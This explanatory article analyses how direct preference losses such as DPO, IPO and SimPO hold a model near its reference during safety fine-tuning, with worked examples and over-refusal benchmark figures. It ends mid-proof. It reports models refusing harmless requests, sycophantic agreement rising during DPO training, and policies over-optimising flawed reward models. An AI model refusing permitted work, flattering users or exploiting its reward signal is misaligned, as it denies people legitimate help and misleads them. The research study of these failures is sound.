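# How direct preference losses hold a model near its reference in safety fine-tuning, and when this prevents collapse

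## Safety fine-tuning on preference pairs, and the ways it can collapse

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Much of this work uses preference pairs, which are two answers to the same request with the better one marked. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, and several related methods train on such pairs directly. Their loss (the quantity that training drives down) scores each answer relative to a frozen reference model, and it is derived from an objective that penalises distance from that reference. People therefore often credit these losses with a built-in constraint against collapse, since a model that has to stay near a working model should not end up refusing everything or producing gibberish. How far that holds depends on what the distance measures and which model is used as the reference.

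### From a probability distribution to a preference loss

Given a prompt x, a language model produces an answer y one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole answer, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to each prompt. For the question "How do I kill a Python process?" it may put most of the probability on answers that give a terminal command or point to the task manager, and a little on a refusal. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so when training raises the probability of one answer, it lowers the total probability of the others.

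Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change that probability. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to give each token of those answers a higher probability. *WildTrace* (2026) notes that the loss usually counts only the answer's tokens, with the prompt as context. Safety data at this stage consist of demonstrations, many of them refusals of harmful requests, and include no examples of answers to avoid.

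*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) represents each preference pair as a triplet of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. When the prompt is harmful, the preferred answer refuses and the rejected answer complies. A well-designed dataset also includes harmless prompts for which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal, because otherwise it would have no examples in which refusing is wrong.

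Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, uses the pairs in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The probability that people prefer one answer to another is then σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function: equal scores mean 50 percent, and a lead of two points means about 88 percent. In the second step the language model generates answers of its own, and training adjusts it to maximise the average of

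r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π_ref is the reference model. The average of the log-ratio is a KL divergence, and β sets its weight. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give three purposes for this penalty: it discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward model, it preserves variety, and it makes the optimisation well-posed. Without it, the best solution puts all probability on the single highest-scoring answer. DPO starts from the same objective but needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples.

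Their survey contradicts itself on the cause of mode collapse, the concentration of output on a few answers. Its introduction attributes collapse to an overly strong KL penalty, while its table of failure modes attributes it to weak regularisation. The objective supports the table. As the penalty weight β grows, the optimum approaches the reference model, including whatever variety the reference had, so a strong penalty keeps output narrow only where the reference was already narrow.

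### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is not symmetric. The reverse KL, written KL(π‖π_ref), averages log(π/π_ref) over answers sampled from the trained model. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages log(π_ref/π) over answers sampled from the reference. Suppose only three answers to the Python question exist, and training could lead from the reference to either of two models:

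| | Reference | Narrowed model | Refusing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal command | 49.5% | 98% | 30% |
| Task manager | 49.5% | 1% | 30% |
| Refusal | 1% | 1% | 40% |
| Reverse KL from reference | 0 | 0.63 | 1.18 |
| Forward KL from reference | 0 | 1.59 | 0.46 |

The two directions of KL rank the models in opposite order. Reverse KL is high when the trained model often gives an answer that the reference almost never gave, as with the refusals in the last column, but it rises little when answers disappear. If the narrowed model dropped the task manager completely and moved that last one percent of probability to the terminal command, its reverse KL would rise only to about 0.69, whereas its forward KL would become infinite. Reverse KL is therefore called mode-seeking, because it only lightly penalizes a model that settles on one of several good answers, and forward KL is called mode-covering.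 RLHF and the objective behind DPO both use reverse KL as the penalty.

### Where the losses are in use, and what they measure distance from

DPO is now typically one of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on an openly documented model family, describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the same sequence in Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe. It also finds that in the 7B Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026) trains a one-billion-parameter model with a short DPO run between distillation from a larger model and the first reinforcement learning runs. These are all open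 recipes, and commercial laboratories may use different ones.

The purpose of the stage has also widened. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, DPO serves mainly to improve capability. The preferred answer comes from a large model (Qwen 3 32B) and the rejected one from a very small model from the same family (Qwen 3 0.6B). This holds for the safety prompts too, so the preferred answer to a harmful prompt may not be a refusal. The later reinforcement learning stage omits the KL penalty, which *Olmo 3* describes as common practice and reports as harmless to stability. DPO is therefore the only one of the three stages with a reference model in its loss.

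In practice, according to Liu and colleagues, the reference is the model that comes out of SFT, so it predates safety training only if the SFT stage contained no safety data. For the 7B reasoning model of Olmo 3, about 90,000 of 2.27 million SFT prompts came from safety datasets, compared with about 11,900 of 200,000 in the DPO stage. A model that starts DPO from such a checkpoint already refuses. If it refuses too much, a penalty on distance from the checkpoint discourages changes to the excessive refusals as well as to the rest of its behavior. A KL of zero then means only that DPO changed nothing.

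Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the diversity of a reasoning model's outputs across its training stages. SFT removed 62 percent of the base model's semantic diversity, and DPO removed only a further 4 points. The DPO model therefore seems to have lost little diversity when compared with its reference, the SFT model, even though it has lost about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

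### Four failures and how to measure them

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, which *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines as failing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one exists. It is measured by the refusal rate on harmless prompts, which means little without the refusal rate on harmful prompts. The extreme case is blanket refusal, where a model refuses every prompt. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a model would be perfectly harmless but completely useless.

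XSTest is a test suite of 250 safe prompts in ten types, handwritten to resemble unsafe prompts in vocabulary, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One type uses words with a second, dangerous meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and another asks about violence in video games. Annotators label each response as full compliance, full refusal, or partial refusal, where the response both refuses and helps. With its original system prompt, the 70B chat version of Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6 percent. Without the system prompt, these rates fell to 14 and 15.6 percent, so refusal rates depend on the instructions as well as the model.

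By 2024 newer models answered nearly all of XSTest, so Cui and colleagues built a larger and harder test, OR-Bench. They had a lightly restricted model write toxic prompts and then rewrite them as harmless ones, and kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. OR-Bench has 80,000 such prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused, and another 600 toxic prompts to check that models still refuse harmful requests. By their estimate, up to about 1.8 percent of the "safe" prompts are in fact toxic, so a model that refuses almost none of them may be answering some toxic ones. Refusal rates on the hard subset are inflated because its prompts were chosen for having been refused, and Llama-2-7B refused 87.4 percent of them.

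The reverse error is loss of refusals, where the model refuses fewer harmful prompts as training proceeds. Evaluations measure it either by comparing the refusal rate on these prompts before and after training, or by the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of toxic prompts that the model answers with unsafe content. A lower refusal rate doesn't always mean more harmful compliance, because a model can respond to a toxic prompt by correcting its premise, without doing harm.

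In generation collapse, the text itself breaks down. A common measure is the repetition rate, which is one minus the ratio of distinct four-token sequences to all four-token sequences. An answer of one token repeated ten times has seven of these sequences, all identical, so its repetition rate is about 86 percent. Refusal tests can miss this failure. Under XSTest's coding rules, any direct attempt at an answer counts as compliance, however inaccurate, and automated judges that must choose between "refusal", "safe compliance" and "unsafe compliance" have no label for gibberish.

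Measuring mode collapse requires many answers to the same prompt. Entropy is the average of −log π(y|x) over the model's own answers, and its exponential gives an effective number of answers. In the table above, that number is 2.1 for the reference, 1.1 for the narrowed model and 3.0 for the refusing model, so this measure counts the refusals as extra variety. For real text, where nearly every string is unique, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt and compared their wording and meaning separately. One of their measures, the Vendi Score, estimates how many different answers the sample contains, from 1 (all the same) to 16. On story prompts, the variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base model and the finished reasoning model, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a count of distinct phrases alone would have shown an improvement.

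A small KL does not rule out any of the four failures, so each needs its own test. Reported figures usually average over many prompts, which can hide large changes on a few of them. If two percent of the prompts in an evaluation are borderline and the model starts to refuse 40 percent of those, as in the table, the average KL rises by only 0.024 nats. If the refusal rate on a harmful prompt falls from 90 to 50 percent, the KL on that prompt rises by 0.51 nats, but averaging hides this too. If one answer in a hundred degenerates into a loop to which the reference gave a chance of one in a million, the KL rises by about 0.08 nats. A model can also stop giving one of two equally good answers while its KL rises by less than 0.7 nats.

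### Over-refusal in current open models

The most extensive recent measurement of refusals comes from Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. They ran 21 open-weight models on OR-Bench, XSTest and two collections of prompts about demographic groups, more than 7.1 million responses in all, and had two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, judge the results. Both judges were also among the models under test. A selection from OR-Bench:

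| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered with unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |

Eight models refused more than 5 percent of the harmless prompts. Newer generations improved, as in the two Llama rows, but unevenly. Llama-3.1-8B still refused 16.32 percent of harmless prompts that mention Jewish people. The refusal rate depends almost as much on the benchmark as on the model. Llama-3-8B refused between 2.80 and 17.08 percent of harmless prompts across benchmarks.

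Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) conclude that the two error rates are effectively independent, because they barely correlate across models (r = −0.032). Cui and colleagues (2024) found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones among 32 models. Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Cui and colleagues compare refusals with refusals, and use the hard subset. Al Hasan and Biswas's figure depends on judgments of what counts as unsafe content, and the two judges agreed poorly on those (r = 0.356, against 0.990 for over-refusal), which tends to pull any correlation towards zero. Their figure is also strongly affected by Airavata, an Indian model that does badly on both error rates. Without it, the published OR-Bench figures give a correlation of roughly −0.38, a modest form of the usual trade-off. A weak trade-off therefore probably exists, but a model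 can still do well on both measures, as Qwen-2.5-32B does.

The audit covers only English prompts and excludes closed commercial systems, and its models were recent as of 2026 but not at the current frontier. Refusal habits varied less within model families than between them. Al Hasan and Biswas take this as a sign that post-training determines those habits, but with so few generations per family, the difference is not statistically significant. They compared finished models that differed in both training data and the sequence of training stages, so their figures cannot separate the effect of a preference loss from the effect of the examples used to train with it.

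## How the reference model enters the loss

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived DPO from the RLHF objective, which includes an explicit KL penalty. They solved that objective for the best possible model, rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the model, and substituted the result into the formula for human preferences. The resulting loss has no explicit KL penalty.

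### The optimum of the penalised objective

For a fixed prompt, write π(y) for the probability of answer y. The RLHF objective, the average of r(y) − β · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], has the solution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where the normalising constant Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers. It makes the probabilities add up to one. To check the solution, solve this equation for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which then becomes

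β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The term β · log Z is the same for every model, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* scores higher than any other model.

The optimum is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. For any two answers,

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r₁ − r₂)/β,

so the log-odds between them shift by the difference in reward divided by β. Take a harmful prompt with only three possible answers:

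| | Reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Hedged answer | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| Compliance | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.0001 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.10 | 1.18 |

At β = 1, the one-point reward lead multiplies the odds of refusal over compliance by 2.7, from 0.6 to about 1.6. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. An answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β · log Z. At β = 1, this threshold is 0.498, close to the hedged answer's reward, so the probability of that answer hardly changes. At β = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.88 and the hedged answer's probability falls almost to zero.

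A model that always refused would lie log(1/0.30) = 1.20 nats from this reference. At β = 1 it would score −0.20 on the objective, below both the unchanged reference (0.40) and the optimum (0.50). At β = 0.1, the default Rafailov and colleagues used, it would score 0.8796, against 0.8801 for the optimum, so the penalty barely separates the two. A reward lead of one point means that people prefer the refusal in 73 percent of comparisons, but at β = 0.1 the optimum refuses 99.5 percent of the time. Developers may want this for a harmful prompt, but the same calculation applies to a borderline harmless prompt on which annotators split 73 to 27.

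### From the optimum to a loss on pairs

Solving the optimum for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z.

This formula is useless for computing rewards directly, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Preferences, however, depend only on differences in reward, through the formula σ(r₁ − r₂) behind RLHF's reward model, known as the Bradley-Terry model. Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the subtraction:

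p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β · log [π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β · log [π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)] ).

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the optimum, so the cancellation loses nothing that matters. In the example at β = 1, the quantity β · log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] is 0.502 for refusal, 0.002 for the hedged answer and −0.498 for compliance. These are the original rewards minus 0.498, so the gaps between them are unchanged.

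The last step replaces the unknown π* with the model in training, π, and adjusts π until it assigns the recorded preferences the highest possible probability. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β · log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β · log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ),

averaged over all pairs. Each term in the bracket is an implicit reward, and their difference is the margin. Training therefore amounts to fitting a reward model to preference data, except that the language model itself serves as the reward model.

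### A fixed offset for each pair

Regrouping the terms of the margin shows how little of the reference remains in the loss. Let Δ be log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), the model's log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, and let Δ_ref be the same quantity for the reference. The loss for the pair is then

−log σ( β · (Δ − Δ_ref) ).

Because the reference model is frozen, Δ_ref is constant for each pair. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published computes this number and subtracts it. A developer could calculate the numbers for all pairs before training and then delete the reference model.

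In the example, the offset for refusal against compliance is log(0.30/0.50) = −0.51. A reference that gave the three answers probabilities of 0.03, 0.92 and 0.05 would have the same offset, and so the same loss on that pair, even though it hedges 92% of the time. KL divergence depends on all the answers the trained model might give, and the DPO loss has no term that measures it. Neither does the loss in Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant that applies a squared loss to the same margin.

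In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe the constraint as "implicitly integrated" into the loss through the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi, in theirs, state more exactly that it holds only at the optimal solution, not during optimisation. In RLHF, the penalty on a sampled answer grows as soon as the model makes that answer much more likely than the reference did, whereas in DPO, distance from the reference affects the loss only through the margins of the recorded pairs.

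### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss shows the role of the offset during training. For one pair with margin m, it is

−β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l) ],

where ∇ denotes the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket sets a direction that favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. The reference does not appear in that bracket. It affects only the weight σ(−m), which determines how strongly the pair counts:

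| Margin | Weight | Growth in odds since the start, β = 1 | Growth in odds since the start, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | ×0.14 | ×0.000000002 |
| 0 | 0.50 | ×1 | ×1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | ×2.7 | ×22,000 |
| 2 | 0.12 | ×7.4 | ×490 million |
| 4 | 0.02 | ×55 | ×2 × 10¹⁷ |

Training normally starts from the reference, so every margin begins at zero and every pair begins with a weight of one half, whether the reference favoured the preferred answer or the rejected one. The weight shrinks as the margin grows. With a small β, the odds have to change enormously before the weight falls much, but small changes per token can add up to this over a whole text. If every token of a 100-token preferred answer gains 0.1 nats and every token of an equally long rejected answer loses 0.1 nats, the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one grow by a factor of about 490 million.

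The weight is always above zero, so a pair with a large margin still pushes the model slightly further from the reference. Pairs with the opposite label push it back. In the example, annotators choose refusal over compliance in 73.1 percent of comparisons and compliance over refusal in 26.9 percent. At a margin of 1, the pairs that favour refusal contribute 0.731 × 0.269 to the gradient, and the pairs that favour compliance contribute 0.269 × 0.731 in the opposite direction. The two cancel, so the odds stop moving at the KL-constrained optimum. Disagreement among the labels therefore limits how far DPO moves the model from the reference, as the KL penalty does in RLHF.

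Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which omits the weight and raises the log-probability of preferred answers while lowering that of rejected ones. A model trained this way to summarise Reddit posts produced long strings of the word "when". The researchers attribute this to minimising the rejected answers' likelihood without constraint, and conclude that DPO's weight matters for preventing it. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference model, because unlikelihood training lacks both the reference and any weight that shrinks as a pair's ranking improves.

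### When minimising the loss gives the constrained optimum

DPO's minimum coincides with π* under four conditions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards, so every comparison has some chance of going either way. If annotators always choose the same answer, a larger margin always lowers the loss and no finite margin is best.
- The data cover all the answers. In the example, comparisons of refusal with compliance and of refusal with the hedged answer are enough, since they fix two sets of odds and the probabilities must add up to one. Without any comparison that includes the hedged answer, its probability could take almost any value.
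- The model can represent π*. The proof by Rafailov and colleagues considers every possible probability distribution, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts and answers and cannot set each probability separately.
- Training fully minimises the loss, averaged over the whole population of comparisons and not only over a finite sample of them.

The derivation also requires the reference model to give every answer a probability above zero, because the implicit reward is otherwise undefined. Language models normally do, although the probability of a particular text may be extremely small.

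Coverage is the hardest of these conditions to meet with real text, because any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Raheja and Pochhi define it using the ratio of an answer's probability under the model to its probability in the data. The average of this ratio over the model's own answers must stay below a fixed bound. If one in a million answers in the data is hedged, a model that always hedges has a ratio of a million. They credit Song and colleagues with a theorem that offline methods such as DPO need the bound to hold for every model that training might produce. Online reinforcement learning needs it only for the optimal model, because it generates new answers and receives a reward for each.

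To improve coverage, Rafailov and colleagues recommend drawing both answers in each pair from the reference model. When the answers come from another model, as is common in public datasets, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and use the result as the reference, so that it at least assigns reasonable probability to text like that in the pairs. They did this in their experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, where the model that wrote the answers was unknown.

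"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested its theory most directly on film reviews. GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on reviews, wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. These gave six pairs per opening, and a sentiment classifier marked the more positive text in each pair as preferred. The classifier also provided the true reward, so the paper could plot reward against measured KL from the reference. At every level of KL, DPO reached a higher reward than the other methods, including PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

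This is good evidence that DPO can balance reward against divergence when the pairs come from the reference model, but weaker evidence for the mechanism in the derivation. The classifier always preferred the more positive text, so the labels on any one pair never disagreed, and a larger margin on that pair would always have lowered the loss. Something else must have helped keep the KL low, perhaps the small learning rate or conflicts between similar pairs.

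### Losses without a reference model

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced, removes the reference altogether. The reward of an answer with |y| tokens is β/|y| · log π(y), the model's average log-probability per token multiplied by β. The loss is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l) − γ ),

where γ is a target margin, the same for all pairs. Dividing by length keeps long answers from scoring worse merely because they contain more tokens. Because the reward is an average per token, β is on a different scale from DPO's, and Meng and colleagues recommend values between 2 and 2.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, a pair's weight in the gradient falls to one half when the preferred answer leads by 0.5 nats per token. SimPO thus keeps a weight that fades, but the point at which it fades no longer depends on where the model started.

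Dropping the reference saves memory and computation, and also addresses a mismatch between training and use. DPO ranks answers by how much their probability has changed relative to the reference, but the trained model generates text from its own probabilities alone. Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO training, average log-probability ranked the two answers in the same order as the implicit reward in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO also outperformed DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare answers to general instructions and does not test safety.

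Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the core of SimPO from an objective that replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus weighted by α. The derivation follows the same steps as DPO's. The optimum is proportional to exp(r/α), with no factor for the reference. In the three-answer example at α = 1, it gives refusal 0.51, the hedged answer 0.31 and compliance 0.19, whatever probabilities the reference assigned. Applied to all possible texts, this optimum would give gibberish the same probability as a fluent answer with the same reward. SimPO's length normalisation and γ do not follow from the derivation; Meng and colleagues added them as practical corrections.

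SimPO models stay fairly close to their starting point even though the SimPO loss has no reference term. Meng and colleagues report a low KL and attribute it to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the general robustness of language models to new training. A low KL after DPO therefore does not prove that the reference term kept it low.

Fixed preference data may be part of the explanation. When Çağatan and Akgün used the entropy bonus in online reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own answers, training often became unstable. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three soon over-optimised, meaning that the reward model's scores rose while the quality of the summaries fell. RLHF with a KL penalty remained stable at that rate. Lower rates helped only the smallest and largest models,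 and the smallest did about as well without the entropy bonus, so the bonus did not make it stable. Each configuration ran only once, so the middle model's different result may be due to chance.

### The objection to the reference term

The mismatch between training and use has also led to proposals that keep the reference for some pairs and drop it for others. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, focus on "pessimistic" pairs, where the reference favours the rejected answer. In their worked example, β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and the model in training has reached Δ = −1, so it still finds the rejected answer 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. But the margin, Δ − Δ_ref, is already 2, so the pair's weight has fallen to 0.119 and training has largely stopped correcting it, which they call premature satisfaction.

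A better reference only partly solves the problem. Yuan and colleagues computed Δ_ref on a large public preference dataset for three references based on Llama-3-8B. Even with one already trained by SimPO, about 45 percent of the pairs were pessimistic. Their method, Hybrid-DPO, replaces Δ_ref with zero when it is negative and otherwise keeps the ordinary DPO loss. In the worked case, this raises the weight from 0.119 to 0.731. With otherwise identical settings, the preferred answer was ahead in 60.4 percent of evaluation pairs under Hybrid-DPO, compared with 55.9 percent under DPO.

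The reported average relative improvement over DPO is 41.2 percent on two benchmarks of general instruction-following. Besides clipping the reference, the method behind that figure uses a stronger reference model and an additional fixed margin. In an ablation on Llama 3, the full method beat DPO by 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, and by about 4.7 points without those two additions. Clipping the reference therefore seems to help by itself, but it accounts for only about half of the gain.

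Whether premature satisfaction is a defect depends on the purpose of the reference. In the three-answer example at β = 1, annotators prefer the hedged answer to compliance in 62 percent of comparisons. The optimum still gives compliance a probability of 0.30 and the hedged answer 0.20, because the reference strongly favoured compliance and the reward gap is too small to reverse that order. This pair is prematurely satisfied by Yuan and colleagues' definition, yet these probabilities are exactly optimal under the KL penalty. Clipping the offset removes the constraint on pairs where the reference gives the rejected answer more probability, which is where the constraint has the most effect.

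Length also complicates the objection, because the log-odds between two answers depend on their lengths. At one nat per token, a preferred answer 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts 50 nats behind. Long helpful answers preferred to short refusals will therefore often start behind, while a short refusal will often start ahead of the long harmful answer it is preferred to. Clipping would then mainly strengthen training on the pairs that teach a model to answer harmless requests. That could reduce over-refusal, but Yuan and colleagues did not test refusals. They also acknowledge that when a label is wrong and the reference correctly ranks the rejected answer higher, their method pushes the model toward the wrong answer more strongly than DPO does.

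## Why the loss can miss large departures from the reference

The loss does not constrain text outside the pairs. If both answers in a pair lose the same proportion of their probability to other text, the loss stays the same. For collapse, this is a bigger problem than the one Yuan and colleagues raise, that the reference constrains some pairs too tightly.

### Two models with the same loss

Suppose the reference responds to a harmful prompt with a refusal 30 percent of the time, with compliance almost 70 percent of the time, and with a string of nonsense once in a million. The data contain one pair for this prompt, in which an annotator preferred the refusal to compliance. At β = 0.1, two very different models fit that pair equally well:

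| | Reference | Refusing model | Nonsense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| Compliance | 0.699999 | 0.000999 | 0.00001 |
| Nonsense | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.98999 |
| Odds of refusal over compliance | 0.43 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Reverse KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 1.2 | 13.6 |

In both models the odds of refusal over compliance are about 2,300 times those in the reference. The logarithm of 2,300 is about 7.76, so the margin is 0.78 and the loss is 0.38. The nonsense model almost never refuses anymore, but its probability of complying fell by an even larger factor, and the loss depends only on the change in the odds.

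The RLHF objective would easily distinguish the two models. At β = 0.1, its penalty subtracts 0.12 points from the refusing model's score and 1.36 from the nonsense model's. Even if a faulty reward model gave nonsense the same one point as a refusal, the nonsense model would score −0.36, well below the unchanged reference's 0.30.

KL divergence can be split into parts to show which of them the loss leaves out. For one prompt, let s be the total probability that the trained model gives to the answers in the pairs, and s_ref the reference's total for the same answers. Then

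KL(π‖π_ref) = s · log(s/s_ref) + (1 − s) · log[(1 − s)/(1 − s_ref)] + s · KL_in + (1 − s) · KL_out,

where KL_in compares the relative probabilities of the answers in the pairs, and KL_out does the same for all other texts. The pairs can determine only KL_in. For the nonsense model KL_in is 1.2 nats, but it counts with a weight of 0.01. The first two terms make up almost all of the 13.6 nats, and they depend on s, which the loss leaves free.

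Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the term "contextual preference accuracy" for what the loss tracks, which is how often the model has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other answer's, compared with the reference. Both models in the table score perfectly on this measure for the one pair. Wills and colleagues note that both answers may still lose probability, so the measure alone doesn't establish that the generated text has improved. Likelihood displacement occurs when the preferred answer's probability falls while the loss improves, and in refusal training it can make a model refuse less.

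More pairs help only if they add new answers. Pairs that link n answers to the same prompt can fix n − 1 odds, but they cannot fix s as long as any text lies outside those pairs. Disagreement among annotators limits how far DPO moves the odds, but it does not fix s either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) gives an example with three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one for the first answer over the second and one for the reverse. If the reference gives those two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest when the margin is zero. A model can reach this minimum by splitting its probability evenly between the two answers, or by giving the third answer almost always and splitting the tiny remainder evenly between the first two.

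### When one answer always wins

The loss can also fail on answers that the pairs do contain, because no finite margin is best when annotators always choose the same answer. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that finite data can produce this situation even where people disagree. If people prefer a refusal to compliance in 80 percent of comparisons, the best margin is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. But if only three annotators judge the pair, all three choose the refusal 51 percent of the time, and with only one annotator the recorded preference is always unanimous.

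The coefficient β is supposed to set the strength of the KL penalty. The log-odds shift by the margin divided by β, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference as long as the margin is finite. If the margin is infinite, the shift is infinite at any β. The loss is then lowest when the rejected answer has zero probability, and β no longer affects where the minimum lies.

Standard RLHF starts from the same labels, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest it is more robust because its reward model fits them imperfectly. Developers regularise that model, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can offset them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

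One experiment demonstrated the effect with three answers, a, b and c, and one label for each pair (a over b, b over c, and a over c). After 18,000 updates, DPO had put almost all probability on a at every value of β tested. The experiment isolates the mechanism but doesn't use a language model. In a real network, similar prompts share parameters, so conflicting labels across those prompts can keep margins finite even if the labels for each individual pair are unanimous.

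Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the use of log-odds, which have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.4 to the log-odds, whereas raising it from 99 to 99.9 percent adds 2.3. Their alternative, IPO, maximises the preference probability itself, minus the usual KL penalty. Up to a constant factor, its loss for one pair is

( log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β) )².

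The log-odds now have a finite target, which is 1/(2β) above the reference's value and corresponds to a margin of one half. At the target, the odds of the preferred answer have grown by a factor of 1.6 if β = 1 and by a factor of 148 if β = 0.1. In the refusal example, this would raise the refusal's share of the two known answers from 30 percent to 41 percent at β = 1, or to 98 percent at β = 0.1. If training overshoots the target, the gradient changes sign and brings the odds back, whereas in DPO the gradient from a unanimous pair always pushes the odds in the same direction. β therefore controls the odds again, even with a single label per pair. Wills and colleagues use a related device in their finite-sample guarantees for DPO, which apply to models whose scores are clipped to a fixed range.

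IPO's finite target does not constrain the probabilities of unseen answers. In the table above, the log-odds of both trained models have risen by 7.76 nats, against an IPO target of 5, so both have the same IPO loss. IPO would reduce the odds in either model without moving the nonsense model's probability back to known answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also criticizes IPO for keeping the ratio of two answers' probabilities near the reference's ratio, but not each answer's probability near its reference value. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge the gap in an appendix. They prove that IPO's loss has a single minimum if the data can contain every answer the model can give, but they find infinitely many minima when one of three answers never appears in the data.

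### How much coverage an offline loss needs

The nonsense answer goes unnoticed because the data do not cover it. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out how much coverage DPO and IPO need, for the case where the answers in the pairs come from the reference. Their condition, global coverage, requires a constant C such that

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

for every prompt, every answer and every model that training could produce.

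Their proof that DPO needs this condition begins with a generous assumption. DPO's implicit rewards are accurate on the answers that the reference gives, with a mean squared error of at most ε. Now suppose that the reference gives two answers and never a third:

1. At the optimum, the first two answers share all the probability.
2. Lower the implicit reward of both by √ε. The mean squared error is now exactly ε, so the assumption still holds.
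3. The probability of each answer shrinks by the factor exp(−√ε/β). With √ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, both lose 9.5 percent.
4. The probabilities must add up to one, so the missing 9.5 percent goes to the third answer. The reference never gives that answer, so the reverse KL is infinite.

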